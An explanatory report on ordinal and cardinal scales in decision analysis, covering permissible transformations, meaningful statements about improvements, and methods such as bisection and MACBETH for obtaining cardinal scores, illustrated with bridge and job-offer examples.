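# Ordinal and cardinal scales for evaluating outcomes: what each allows a decision maker to say about improvements

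## What makes a score ordinal or cardinal?

Decision analysts usually assign a number to each possible result of a decision, because a list of numbers is easier to work with than a long series of pairwise comparisons. An ordinal score records only which results are better than others, while a cardinal score also records how much better they are. The rules for distinguishing the two come from measurement theory, which studies how numbers can represent things that are not numbers.

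Suppose a town council has to do something about an old footbridge and has four options. Two clerks score them separately.

| Option | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the old bridge | 0 | 0 |
| New timber bridge | 20 | 20 |
| New steel bridge | 90 | 30 |
| New stone bridge | 100 | 100 |

The clerks agree on the order of the bridges but disagree about the gaps between them. Going from timber to steel adds 70 points for Clerk A and 10 for Clerk B, while going from steel to stone adds 10 for Clerk A and 70 for Clerk B. Whether either clerk made a mistake depends on what the council asked for, which the table doesn't show. If the council asked only for a ranking, both clerks did the job, and the sizes of the gaps reflect only the numbers they happened to pick. If the council wanted to know how much better each bridge is than the next, at least one clerk is wrong.

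### Outcomes and preference orders

An outcome is a possible result of a decision, here a repaired bridge or some kind of new one. A criterion, which many books call an attribute, is one respect in which people judge outcomes, such as cost or durability. A score is a number assigned to an outcome, either on a single criterion or overall.

An overall score is based on the decision maker's preference order, which records, for each pair of outcomes, whether each is at least as good as the other. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to measurement for decisions with multiple criteria, gives the two conditions that this order must meet before numbers can represent it. It must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. It must also be transitive, meaning that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least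 as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. For a finite list of outcomes, these conditions are also sufficient, so there is a score V such that V(a) ≥ V(b) exactly when a is at least as good as b.

We can easily construct such a score by counting, for each outcome, how many outcomes on the list it is at least as good as, including itself. The repaired bridge gets 1, timber 2, steel 3 and stone 4.

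That makes three scores for the same four bridges, and there are infinitely many more. Suppose U and V both represent one preference order. If V(a) = V(b), the decision maker is indifferent between a and b, so U(a) = U(b). If V(a) > V(b), the decision maker prefers a, so U(a) > U(b). U is therefore a strictly increasing function of V, meaning that a larger value of V always gives a larger value of U. Conversely, any strictly increasing function of V represents the same order. For example, changing 90 to 30 in Clerk A's scores and keeping the rest gives Clerk B's scores.

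### Permissible transformations

A permissible (or "admissible") transformation changes the numbers on a scale but keeps everything the scale records. Converting lengths from inches to centimetres is permissible because it preserves every fact about the lengths, but squaring the numbers is not. Scales can be classified by which transformations are permissible, and the more transformations are permissible for a scale, the less its numbers record.

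The classification goes back to the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, and had ended in disagreement, mostly about what "measurement" means. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed calling any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule a measurement, and then asking what kind it is. He distinguished four kinds: nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio. Numerals on a nominal scale are only names, like the numbers on football shirts. They don't record an order, so they can't show that one outcome is better than another. The table therefore omits nominal scales. It adds the absolute scale, which is missing from the 1946 paper. Stevens then classed counting as a ratio scale, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's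 *Measurement in Science*, he named absolute scales in 1959.

| Scale | What it records | Permissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any strictly increasing relabelling | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Order and relative size of differences | v' = av + b, with a positive | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | All of that, and ratios of levels | v' = av, with a positive | Mass in kilograms |
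| Absolute | The number itself | None except v' = v | A count of people in a room |

Each row allows fewer changes than the row above it. Finishing places can be replaced with any numbers that keep the same order. A race official could change 1, 2, 3 to 1, 50, 51 without losing any information, because places don't show whether the winner led by a second or an hour. (Places give the best result the lowest number. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, also allow an ordinal scale to be reversed, but for scoring outcomes it is simpler to keep higher numbers for better outcomes and allow only increasing changes.) For mass, we can change only the unit, and for a count we can't change even that. "Stendhal weighed 150" has no clear meaning without a unit such as pounds, but the ratio of Stendhal's weight to Jane Austen's is the same in pounds and kilograms.

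Scales differ in how many values a person can choose freely before all the others are fixed. A count allows no free choices, and mass allows one, which is the mass that gets the number 1. An interval scale allows two. Celsius gives freezing water 0 and boiling water 100, while Fahrenheit gives them 32 and 212. These two pairs determine the conversion F = aC + b, with a = (212 − 32)/(100 − 0) = 9/5 and b = 32. On an ordinal scale, no fixed number of choices determines the rest, because the remaining values can still move up or down between their neighbours.

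When the thing measured varies continuously, no type of scale has exactly three free choices, or any larger finite number. Narens (1981), in *On the Scales of Measurement*, proved this for ordered scales on which a person can freely place exactly n values, in the right order, and thereby fix all the rest. If n is 1, the scale is always a ratio scale, and if n is 2, it is always an interval scale. Narens suggests that this may partly explain why science has used so few types of scale.

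When the list of outcomes is short, a scale can fall between ordinal and cardinal. Suppes and Zinnes describe "hyperordinal" scales, which record only the order of the outcomes and the order of the differences between them. Changing the scores 1, 2, 4, 8 to 1, 2, 5, 15 is permissible on such a scale, because every difference that was larger than another is still larger, yet no formula of the form av + b produces the new numbers. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) point out in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that percentages fit Stevens's list badly for a different reason. They have a floor and a ceiling, so even adding a constant can push them out of range.

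From here on, this report calls a scale cardinal if it is at least an interval scale, which includes ratio and absolute scales. Rast (2024), in *Does "Better Than" Have a Common Scale?*, likewise counts both interval and ratio scales as cardinal. Economists have argued over the term, and usage still varies. Harvey and Østerdal (2006), in *Cardinal Scales for Public Health Evaluation*, reserve it for scores whose differences represent someone's comparisons of changes, such as one improvement in a patient's health against another. A later article, *Cardinal Scales for Health Evaluation*, accordingly distinguishes cardinal scales from "expected-utility scales", which analysts derive from choices between gambles. The broader definition used here counts those as cardinal too.

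### Meaningful statements

A score's scale type determines which claims about the numbers are also claims about the outcomes. Under Suppes and Zinnes's test, a numerical statement is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation of the numbers in it. If a permissible transformation can make a true statement false, the statement's truth depends partly on the choice of numbers.

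Temperature shows how the test works. If the maximum was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and 110 today, the statement that today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's is true in Fahrenheit. In Celsius, the same readings are 37.8 and 43.3, their ratio is 1.15, and the statement is false. The ratio of the two levels fails the test because the statement's truth depends on the scale, even though the weather is the same.

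A ratio of temperature differences is the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius. If the maximum temperature was 60 °F yesterday, is 79 °F today and will be 99 °F tomorrow, the first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, so their ratio is 19/20 = 0.95. In Celsius, the three temperatures are 15.56, 26.11 and 37.22, so the rises are about 10.56 and 11.11, and their ratio is also 0.95.

The algebra shows that this is no accident of the chosen days. Put v' = av + b into a ratio of differences:

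(v₂' − v₁') / (v₃' − v₂') = a(v₂ − v₁) / a(v₃ − v₂) = (v₂ − v₁) / (v₃ − v₂)

In a ratio of differences, the subtractions remove the constant b and the division removes a. A ratio of levels, (av₂ + b)/(av₁ + b), has no subtraction to remove b, so it equals v₂/v₁ only if b is zero or v₁ and v₂ are equal.

Adding the words "in Fahrenheit" to the failed statement would make it definitely true or definitely false. But as Suppes and Zinnes observe, it would then describe the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units, and no meteorological experiment could show that Fahrenheit was the right choice.

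Meaningful does not mean true. "A mouse has more mass than an elephant" passes the test easily, being false in every unit. Nor does the test sort arithmetical operations into allowed and forbidden ones. Suppes and Zinnes show that on an interval scale it is meaningless to say that two days' maximum temperatures add up to more than a third day's, but meaningful to say that January's average maximum was higher than February's, although working out an average also involves adding temperatures. What has to pass is the whole statement. (Stevens drew conclusions from his scale types about which statistics researchers may compute, and statisticians have argued over those ever since.)

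### What the numbers were for

A decision maker needs to know a score's scale type before using it to describe improvements, but can't tell the type by looking at the numbers. The column 1, 2, 3, 4 could be finishing places, temperatures, masses or numbers of children, and a ranking written as 12.5, 48.1, 93.7 is still a ranking. Velleman and Wilkinson warn that the scale type "may not be evident at all", and Suppes and Zinnes make the stronger point that the assigned numbers alone can never determine it. One also has to know which facts the numbers are supposed to represent.

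Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of someone on a desert island who has five straight rods and no ruler. Laying the rods side by side shows that rod 5 is the longest, then rod 4, and so on down to rod 1. The islander also joins some of them end to end and finds that rods 1 and 5 together are longer than 3 and 4 together, which are longer than 1 and 2 together, which are longer than rod 5 alone.

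| Rod | Assignment P | Assignment Q | Assignment R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 15 | 91 | 16 |
| 3 | 20 | 92 | 17 |
| 4 | 21 | 93 | 18 |
| 5 | 28 | 100 | 29 |

All three assignments correctly record which single rod is longer than which. They differ in whether adding two rods' numbers predicts how the joined rods compare. Rods 1 and 5 joined are longer than rods 3 and 4 joined, but Q gives the first pair a total of 110 and the second 185. P gives 42 and 41, and R gives 43 and 35, so both order these pairs correctly, and both also get the other joined comparisons right. Q's numbers don't look any worse than the others, and they fail only when the islander uses them to record more than order.

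P and R do not yet put length on a ratio scale. Both give rod 1 the number 14, so if they differed only in the unit, they would agree on every rod, and they don't. They even conflict over a comparison the islander hasn't made. By P, rods 2 and 3 together are exactly as long as rods 1 and 4 together (35 each), while by R they are longer, 33 to 32. The islander can resolve such disagreements with many exact copies of one standard rod, by laying copies end to end beside each rod and counting them, then repeating with copies half as long, and so on. In the limit, only the choice of standard rod is left open, and length is on a ratio scale.

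Preferences work the same way, except that nobody can physically combine two bridges to measure the total satisfaction. The extra facts must come from elsewhere, and one source is the decision maker's own judgements about which improvements are bigger, which analysts call strength of preference. Smith and Dyer (2021) note in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that any increasing transformation of a score keeps the preference order, but only a positive linear one (av + b, with a positive) also keeps strength of preference. Whether Clerk A's 0, 20, 90, 100 is ordinal or cardinal therefore depends on what the clerk asked the councillors. If the clerk asked them only to rank the bridges, the scale is ordinal and 0, 20, 30, 100 would have done equally well. If the clerk asked them to space the four bridges so that the gaps matched how much better they thought each one was, and they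 could do so consistently, the same numbers are on an interval scale and Clerk B's are wrong.

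## Which comparisons of improvement does each kind of score support?

An improvement is a move from one outcome to a better one. A decision maker may want to claim that one improvement is bigger than another, that it is twice as big, or that an outcome is 20% better than the present one. These claims need different kinds of score. Smith and Dyer use an example, borrowed from a 1986 textbook by von Winterfeldt and Edwards, that we can use to test all three. A new medical doctor has offers of assistant professorships in five cities. At an analyst's request, she scores the locations alone, ignoring salary and prestige, and gives 100 to the city she likes best and 0 to the one she likes least. The last column of the table replaces her scores with different numbers in the same order.

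| City | Doctor's score | Relabelled score |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 100 | 100 |
| Boston | 60 | 90 |
| Los Angeles | 40 | 80 |
| Chicago | 15 | 70 |
| Ann Arbor | 0 | 0 |

By the doctor's scores, moving from Boston to San Francisco gains 40 points and moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago gains 15. After the relabelling, the same moves gain 10 and 70. The step from Ann Arbor to Chicago was the smallest of the four between cities next to each other in the ranking, and now it is the biggest.

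As with the clerks' scores for the bridges, the relabelling is permissible only if the doctor was just ranking the cities. In that case, it would be meaningless to claim that going from Boston to San Francisco is the bigger improvement. (Averages depend on the gaps too, so a relabelling can also reverse a comparison of two groups' average scores.) But Smith and Dyer's doctor meant the gaps to show her strength of preference, so for her, going from Boston to San Francisco is the bigger improvement.

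### What a ranking can settle

Economists often write that differences between ordinal scores mean nothing at all. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, quotes several recent examples and shows that this goes too far, because a ranking does settle some comparisons of improvements. Suppose x is better than y, and y is better than z. For any score v that keeps this order,

v(x) − v(z) = [v(x) − v(y)] + [v(y) − v(z)]

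Both brackets are positive, so the whole improvement is larger than either part. An increasing relabelling can change the size of each bracket but not its sign, so this remains true under every such relabelling. The argument also works when the smaller improvement lies strictly inside the larger one, as Chicago to Boston lies inside Ann Arbor to San Francisco. The sum then has three brackets instead of two.

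A relabelling can reverse any other comparison between two improvements. Suppose neither the move from b to a nor the move from d to c contains the other, and assume for simplicity that no two outcomes tie. The moves can't end at the same outcome, because the one that started lower would then contain the other. We can therefore label the moves so that a is better than c. Then b must be better than d, because otherwise the first move would contain the second.

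Adding a large number K to the score of a and of everything better than a keeps the order of the outcomes and adds K points to the move from b to a. The move from d to c stays the same size, since c and d are both worse than a. If K is large enough, the move from b to a is bigger. Subtracting K instead from the original scores of d and of everything worse than d also keeps the order, but adds K points to the move from d to c. This doesn't change the move from b to a, since a and b are both better than d, so the move from d to c is bigger if K is large enough. The same ranking is therefore compatible with either move being the bigger improvement.

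With the doctor's cities, lowering Ann Arbor from 0 to −30 reverses a comparison of improvements without changing the ranking. Going from Ann Arbor to Chicago then gains 45 points, while going from Boston to San Francisco gains 40. Comparisons can also reverse when the improvements partly overlap. Going from Los Angeles to San Francisco gains 60 points and going from Chicago to Boston gains 45, but if we lower both Chicago and Ann Arbor by 20, going from Chicago to Boston gains 65.

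Five cities allow ten improvements, and so 45 comparisons between two different improvements. In 25 of these, one improvement contains the other, so the ranking determines which is bigger. In 20 of those 25, the two improvements share a starting point or an endpoint, so the comparison only repeats that one city is better than another. Only five of the 25 involve four different cities, and there are ten other four-city comparisons that the ranking does not determine.

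Baccelli counts differently, fixing two differences among four outcomes, one from a to b and one from c to d, and going through all 24 possible rankings of the four. Eight of the rankings, or a third, don't determine which difference is greater. In 12 of the 24, one difference is a gain and the other is a loss, so the ranking settles the comparison. Among the remaining 12, the proportion left open is two thirds, the same as for the doctor's cities.

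### Difference consistency

The result on nested improvements holds for any numerical score, but a person's opinions can violate it. The doctor could prefer San Francisco to Boston but think that, starting from Ann Arbor, Boston would be the bigger improvement. No score can represent both opinions, because her ranking requires v(San Francisco) > v(Boston), while her opinion about improvements requires v(Boston) − v(Ann Arbor) > v(San Francisco) − v(Ann Arbor), which simplifies to v(Boston) > v(San Francisco).

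Analysts rule this out with an assumption called difference consistency. If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then going from z to x must be at least as big an improvement as going from z to y. Smith and Dyer list it among the conditions for a measurable value function, a score whose levels represent preference and whose differences represent strength of preference. They follow Dyer and Sarin (1979), whose *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* built a theory of such scores and showed that they are on an interval scale.

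Some economists doubt that it means anything to call one improvement bigger than another. Smith and Dyer cite Mark Machina, who wrote in 1981 that he would respond to such a question by asking what it meant. When two moves start from the same point, difference consistency supplies a meaning: the bigger improvement is the one that ends at the better outcome. Machina's objection still applies to comparing a move from Boston to San Francisco with one from Ann Arbor to Chicago, because the doctor has to make a judgement that goes beyond her ranking.

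Difference consistency does not guarantee that a suitable score exists. Suppose a councillor ranks four footbridges, from worst to best, as repaired, timber, steel and stone. The councillor thinks that steel to stone is a bigger improvement than repaired to timber, and that repaired to steel is a bigger improvement than timber to stone. Neither opinion compares nested improvements, so neither violates difference consistency. But repaired to steel and timber to stone both include the step from timber to steel. Subtracting that step from each makes repaired to timber bigger than steel to stone, which contradicts the first opinion. Gerasimou (2020) gives an example with this pattern in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities* and notes that differences between scores can't represent it.

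For scores to exist, improvements also have to add up. If each of two successive steps is at least as big as its counterpart, the two steps together must be at least as big as the two counterparts together, in whichever order the counterparts come. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson called a condition of this kind an "arbitrary restriction" on a person's preferences. Baccelli answers that it is less arbitrary than it looks, because the comparisons that follow from a ranking already obey it. In his view, a ranking mainly lacks completeness, since it leaves some pairs of improvements uncompared. But people can still break the condition when they compare those remaining pairs, as the councillor did.

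### Bigger improvements and multiples of improvements

If the doctor's scores are on an interval scale, the only permissible changes have the form v' = av + b, where a is positive. As with the temperatures, such a change multiplies every difference by a. The bigger of two improvements therefore stays bigger, and the ratio between them stays the same, so "a bigger improvement" and "twice the improvement" are both meaningful.

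Changes like this happen in practice. Suppose the doctor gets a sixth offer, from a new city. She prefers Ann Arbor to the new city by as much as she prefers Los Angeles to Chicago, which is 25 points, so the new city would score −25. To keep the worst city at 0 and the best at 100, she rescales every score with v' = 0.8v + 20.

| City | Score with five offers | Score with six offers |
|---|---|---|
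| San Francisco | 100 | 100 |
| Boston | 60 | 68 |
| Los Angeles | 40 | 52 |
| Chicago | 15 | 32 |
| Ann Arbor | 0 | 20 |
| Sixth city | – | 0 |

Her opinions of the original five cities have not changed. Moving from Boston to San Francisco used to gain 40 points, twice the 20 gained by moving from Los Angeles to Boston. The two moves now gain 32 and 16 points, so the ratio is still 2. Moving from Boston to San Francisco also still gains more than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago, which gains 12 points.

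However, a number of points means nothing by itself. The improvement from Los Angeles to Boston was 20 points and is now 16, because the unit has changed. One can describe the size of an improvement on an interval scale only by comparing it with another on the same scale.

### Twice as good and 20% better

With five offers, Boston's score is 50% higher than Los Angeles's (60 against 40). With six offers, it is only 31% higher (68 against 52). The doctor hasn't changed her mind about either city. The percentage fell only because the new offer moved the scale's zero point.

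If the sixth city is s points below Ann Arbor on her original scale, Boston's percentage lead over Los Angeles is

100 × 20 / (40 + s)

The multiplier a doesn't appear because it cancels. Boston is "20% better" than Los Angeles when s = 60 and "5% better" when s = 360. The percentage rises if the zero moves up. If there is no sixth offer and Ann Arbor withdraws, Chicago becomes the worst city and gets 0, which makes Boston 80% better than Los Angeles. If Chicago withdraws too, Los Angeles gets 0 and the percentage is undefined. Putting the zero at 20 on the original scale would make Boston exactly "twice as good" as Los Angeles. The doctor could produce almost any percentage by moving the zero, and none of them would describe her preferences.

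The doctor can use percentages that compare one improvement with another, because ratios of improvements pass the test. Moving from Los Angeles to Boston covers a third of the distance from Los Angeles to San Francisco, since 20/60 and 16/48 are both 1/3. It also covers 20% of the distance from Ann Arbor to San Francisco, since 20/100 and 16/80 are both 0.2. But she has to name the cities at both ends of the distance. "20% of the distance from worst to best" was true with five offers and became false with six, because "worst" now refers to a different city.

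A ratio scale has a fixed zero, so it is meaningful to say that one score is 20% higher than another. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, give the example of age, which people can count in years, months or weeks, but always from birth, the natural starting point. A person of 24 is 20% older than a person of 20, and the percentage is the same in months (288 against 240). If everyone counted from their fifth birthday, the ages would be 19 and 15 and the difference would be 27%.

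The doctor's 0 is just the score of the worst city on her list. To call one city 20% better than another, she would need a zero whose meaning didn't depend on which offers she has. She can pick the best of five cities without such a zero, though some other decisions do require one.

Many criteria have a fixed zero. A salary of $120,000 is 20% more than one of $100,000, and converting both to yen at the same exchange rate doesn't change that percentage. But the higher pay doesn't make the job 20% better, even for someone who cares only about pay, because the extra $20,000 may matter a great deal to one person and very little to another. Although the amount of money is on a ratio scale, a score for how much the doctor values it may be only on an interval scale.

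### Ordering improvements without fixing their ratios

If the doctor can tell which of any two improvements is bigger but never by how much, her scores are on a hyperordinal scale. When there are only a few outcomes, these comparisons can leave the ratios between improvements largely undetermined.

Suppes and Zinnes give an example with three outcomes that score 1, 1.5 and 3. If the scores record only the order of the outcomes and the fact that the upper step is bigger than the lower one, we can keep 1 and 1.5 and replace the 3 with any number above 2. The ratio of the upper step to the lower one can therefore be any number above 1. With a top score of 2.1, the upper step is 1.2 times the lower one. With 3 it is 3 times the lower one, and with 501.5 it is 1,000 times.

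Even when the top and bottom scores are fixed, knowing which step between scores is bigger doesn't determine how much bigger it is. Gerasimou compares the scores 10, 6, 0 with 10, 7, 0. The lower step is bigger than the upper one in both, but the ratio is 6/4 = 1.5 in the first and 7/3 ≈ 2.3 in the second. Any middle score above 5 and below 10 puts the two steps in the same order. Gerasimou traces scales of this kind to the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who called them ordered metric scales in 1950.

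Ranking the improvements between the doctor's five cities also doesn't determine how many times as big one improvement is as another. If her other four scores stay the same, Chicago's score can be anywhere above 0 and below 20 without changing any of the 45 comparisons between improvements, including ties such as the one between Boston to San Francisco and Ann Arbor to Los Angeles (40 points each). But Boston to San Francisco is 40 times as big an improvement as Ann Arbor to Chicago if Chicago scores 1, and only about twice as big if Chicago scores 19.

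We can't learn how many times as big one improvement is as another by numbering them in order of size, because the numbers are only an ordinal scale of improvements. If we count ties as one place, the doctor's ten improvements take eight places, with Ann Arbor to Chicago in place 1 and Boston to San Francisco in place 4. That doesn't make Boston to San Francisco four times as big as Ann Arbor to Chicago. Gerasimou gives the same warning about such rankings in general.

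Equalities between improvements narrow the possibilities. If the doctor judged all four steps between neighbouring cities to be equal, each would be a quarter of the whole range and the scores would have to be 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, apart from the choice of zero and unit. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies when a set of equalities is enough to fix all the steps up to a common multiplier. Four unknown steps require three independent equations. The doctor's scores satisfy only one, which is that the step from Boston to San Francisco equals the two lowest steps together. (Los Angeles to San Francisco also ties with Ann Arbor to Boston, but this is the same equation with the step from Los Angeles to Boston added to both sides.)

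When there are more outcomes, the order of the differences between them usually leaves fewer possible scales. Suppes and Zinnes suggest that with 20 or more outcomes, and no steps that are extremely large or small compared with the rest, this order comes reasonably close to determining an interval scale.

On a continuous range of outcomes, the order of the differences fixes every score once we choose numbers for the two ends, and an interval scale leaves us the same choice. Suppose the scores fill the range from 0 to 1, and we relabel them in a way that keeps the order of all improvements and leaves the ends at 0 and 1. The outcome that scored 1/2 splits the range into two equal improvements. The relabelling must keep these equal, so the outcome still scores 1/2. Applying the same argument to each half fixes the scores of 1/4 and 3/4, then the eighths, the sixteenths and so on. Any other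 outcome lies between two fixed scores that can be as close together as we like, so its score can't change either.

In the 1930s, economists argued over whether people who can compare differences in utility must have a cardinal scale. Basu (1982), in *Determinateness of the Utility Function*, shows that the answer depends on which outcomes are available. Inferring a cardinal scale from comparable differences was valid in the 1930s framework because the economists implicitly assumed an unrestricted domain. The inference fails in general, but it holds for continuous scores on a connected space, which is roughly a range without gaps. *On the notion of measurable utility* (2023) also considers scores on connected spaces that represent both preference and its intensity, and finds them unique up to changes of the form av + b.

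### Statements each scale supports

The table applies these results to the doctor's cities. "Yes" marks a statement that is meaningful on that scale, whether or not it is true. The "ordered differences" column is for scales that record only the order of the outcomes and the order of all the differences between them.

| Statement | Ordinal | Ordered differences | Interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
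| Boston is better than Los Angeles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ann Arbor to San Francisco is a bigger improvement than Ann Arbor to Boston (nested) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement than Ann Arbor to Chicago (not nested) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boston to San Francisco is twice the improvement of Los Angeles to Boston | No | Not unless enough equalities fix the ratio | Yes | Yes |
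| Boston is 20% better than Los Angeles | No | No | No | Yes |

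## How can a cardinal score be obtained?

To get a cardinal score, an analyst needs more information than a ranking provides. The extra information can come from questions about improvements or from choices that involve something besides the outcomes, such as chance, money or a second criterion. Each method relies on a different assumption to turn comparisons into a scale.

### From Pareto's remark to Alt's theorem

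In 1909 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto considered a consumer faced with four baskets of goods. He wrote that the consumer might know whether moving from one basket to another would bring more satisfaction than moving between the other two. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) recount in *Choice-based cardinal utility* that Pareto dismissed the idea because he thought such comparisons were too imprecise for science and his theory of demand needed only a ranking of the baskets.

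Oskar Lange took up the remark in 1934 and argued that anyone who could rank these transitions would have a cardinal scale, but his proof was unsound. According to *On the notion of measurable utility*, Lange showed that if a smooth score v represents the rankings of both outcomes and transitions, then every other such score has the form av + b. He did not show when such a score exists.

The mathematician Franz Alt filled that gap in 1936 with seven conditions on a person's comparisons that guarantee a continuous score. Austrian economists were debating the question at the time. Most of them held by then that people can rank utilities but not measure them, yet they accepted that people can also rank differences of utility (Moscati, 2013, *Austrian Debates on Utility Measurement from Menger to Hayek*). Alt's paper was in German and had few readers outside German-speaking countries. Nearly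 twenty years later, the philosopher Patrick Suppes and his student Muriel Winet still wrote that they knew of no adequate set of axioms for utility differences.

Economists now call a score "cardinal" if it is unique up to a change of the form av + b, but they did not at first use the word this way. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) traces how they arrived at the present definition and dates the process to 1909–1944, when ordinal utility was also taking over demand theory.

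R. G. D. Allen wrote in 1935 that nobody could learn how people rank improvements from their choices, only from introspection or by questioning them. Some of the methods below use questions for this reason. The others are attempts to infer the ranking from choices, which Allen thought impossible.

### The difference axioms

The notation y→x stands for the move from outcome y to outcome x, and y→x ≽ w→z means that the person considers the move from y to x at least as big an improvement as the move from w to z. A move to a worse outcome counts as a negative improvement. The sign ~ means that two moves are equally big improvements. The usual axioms come from *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky.

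| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ordering | The person can compare any two moves, and the comparisons are transitive |
| Sign reversal | If y→x ≽ w→z, then z→w ≽ x→y |
| Adding adjacent steps | If z→y ≽ z′→y′ and y→x ≽ y′→x′, then z→x ≽ z′→x′ |
| Solvability | If w→z is an improvement no bigger than y→x, there are outcomes s and t such that y→s ~ w→z and t→x ~ w→z |
| Archimedean condition | If outcomes rise in equal steps and never pass some fixed outcome, there are only finitely many of them |

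Ordering improvements gives an ordinal scale of them, but not yet a cardinal scale of outcomes. Sign reversal means that if going from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger gain than going from Ann Arbor to Chicago, then going from San Francisco back to Boston is a bigger loss than going from Chicago back to Ann Arbor. The analyst therefore doesn't need to ask about losses.

The other three axioms make it possible to measure an improvement by counting. The decision maker chooses a small improvement as the unit. Solvability guarantees an outcome exactly one unit above the worst, a second outcome one unit above that, and so on. Adding adjacent steps ensures that any two improvements made up of the same number of steps are equally big. The Archimedean condition ensures that the count ends. A councillor who thought that no number of small gains in a bridge's appearance could add up to a gain in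 safety would violate this condition, and no ordinary numbers could represent that opinion.

If seven units fit inside an improvement but eight don't, the improvement is between 7 and 8 units. If 15 half-units fit but 16 don't, it is between 7.5 and 8. Smaller units narrow the range further. The only free choices are which outcome gets 0 and which improvement gets 1, so the result is an interval scale.

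When outcomes vary without gaps, a shorter list of axioms is enough. Hosoya (2021) proves in *An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* that a complete and transitive ordering of moves needs only three further conditions. The first two are difference consistency and continuity, which prevents tiny changes in the outcomes from abruptly reversing a comparison. The third is the "crossover" axiom, under which y→x ~ w→z if and only if z→x ~ w→y. This is why the doctor's tie between moving from Boston to San Francisco and moving from Ann Arbor to Los Angeles came with a second tie, between moving from Los Angeles to San Francisco and moving from Ann Arbor to Boston. Lloyd Shapley had proved the same result in 1975 for outcomes on a line.

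One of the eleven axioms in Suppes and Winet's *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (1955) makes the move from x to y the same size as the move from y to x. The axioms therefore compare the sizes of moves and ignore their direction. Baccelli and Mongin object that, as a claim about preferences, this would make a person indifferent between moving up and moving down the scale.

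Even if all the axioms hold, the scale is cardinal only if we agree to represent improvements by subtraction. Take four outcomes that score 0, 1, 2 and 4, and replace each score v with 2 to the power v, which gives 1, 2, 4 and 16. Subtracting neighbouring scores on the first scale gives 1, 1 and 2, and dividing them on the second gives 2, 2 and 4, so every comparison between improvements is the same. Baccelli and Mongin call such scores "relatively cardinal", meaning that they are unique up to av + b once the form of the representation is fixed.

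### Asking about improvements directly

Direct rating, which the doctor used for her cities, is the quickest method. The analyst fixes the scores of the best and worst outcomes, and the decision maker spaces the others between them to match her strength of preference. This assumes that she can turn a feeling about gaps into numbers with the right proportions, and asking her to do so doesn't ensure that she can. Luce and Suppes report a similar complaint against Stevens, who asked people to match the ratios between sensations and concluded that he had a ratio scale. His critic Joel Michell thought this was little more than a play on the word "ratio". The analyst can at least test the ratings by asking the decision maker to compare improvements without mentioning numbers. If the doctor said that going from Los Angeles to Boston (20 points) was a bigger improvement than going from Boston to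 San Francisco (40 points), at least one of her ratings would be wrong.

Bisection can produce a cardinal score without numerical ratings from the decision maker. She says which of two improvements is bigger, and the analyst adjusts the middle outcome, where one improvement ends and the other begins, until she can't say which is bigger. Smith and Dyer take the method from a textbook by Craig Kirkwood and describe it for criteria that vary continuously.

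Suppose a councillor is judging how long a new footbridge will last, and the possibilities run from 20 to 100 years. An analyst scores 20 years as 0 and 100 years as 100.

1. The analyst asks whether 20 to 60 years or 60 to 100 years is the bigger improvement. The councillor picks 20 to 60, so the midpoint is below 60.
2. The analyst tries 40. The councillor now thinks the upper improvement, 40 to 100, is bigger, so the midpoint is above 40.
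3. At 45 the councillor can't choose. A lifetime of 45 years gets 50 points.
4. The same questions about the range from 20 to 45 lead to 31 years, which gets 25 points. For the range from 45 to 100 they lead to 68 years, which gets 75.

| Lifetime in years | 20 | 31 | 45 | 68 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

Another round would add four more points. For lifetimes in between, the analyst can draw straight lines between the points, so 60 years scores 50 + 25 × 15/23, or about 66. The table also implies that going from 31 to 45 years is exactly as big an improvement as going from 45 to 68, a comparison the councillor hasn't made yet. If the councillor disagrees, the answers are inconsistent and at least one of the midpoints has to change.

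Bisection assumes that a midpoint exists and that equal steps add up. Hosoya's proof shows why a midpoint must exist when the range of outcomes has no gaps. As the middle outcome moves up from the bottom of the range, the lower improvement grows from nothing and the upper one shrinks to nothing, so at some point they are equal. The proof then builds the whole score from repeated midpoints, much as the analyst does. Suppes and Winet thought it more reasonable to assume midpoints than points at other arbitrary fractions, partly because psychologists already asked people to pick a tone halfway between two others.

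The method needs a continuous range of options, but there may be nothing halfway between a timber bridge and a steel one, and the doctor can't ask for an offer from a city between Chicago and Los Angeles. Suppes and Winet admit that the six household appliances in their example are too few to satisfy their axioms, though more items would come closer.

For short lists of outcomes, analysts can use MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique), which Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick developed in the 1990s. The decision maker compares two outcomes at a time and describes the difference between them as very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. An improvement in a higher category must raise the score more than an improvement in a lower category. Software then checks whether any scores meet all these requirements.

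Suppose a councillor judges the four footbridges like this.

| Improvement | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Timber to steel | Weak |
| Repaired to timber | Moderate |
| Steel to stone | Strong |
| Timber to stone | Strong |
| Repaired to steel | Very strong |
| Repaired to stone | Extreme |

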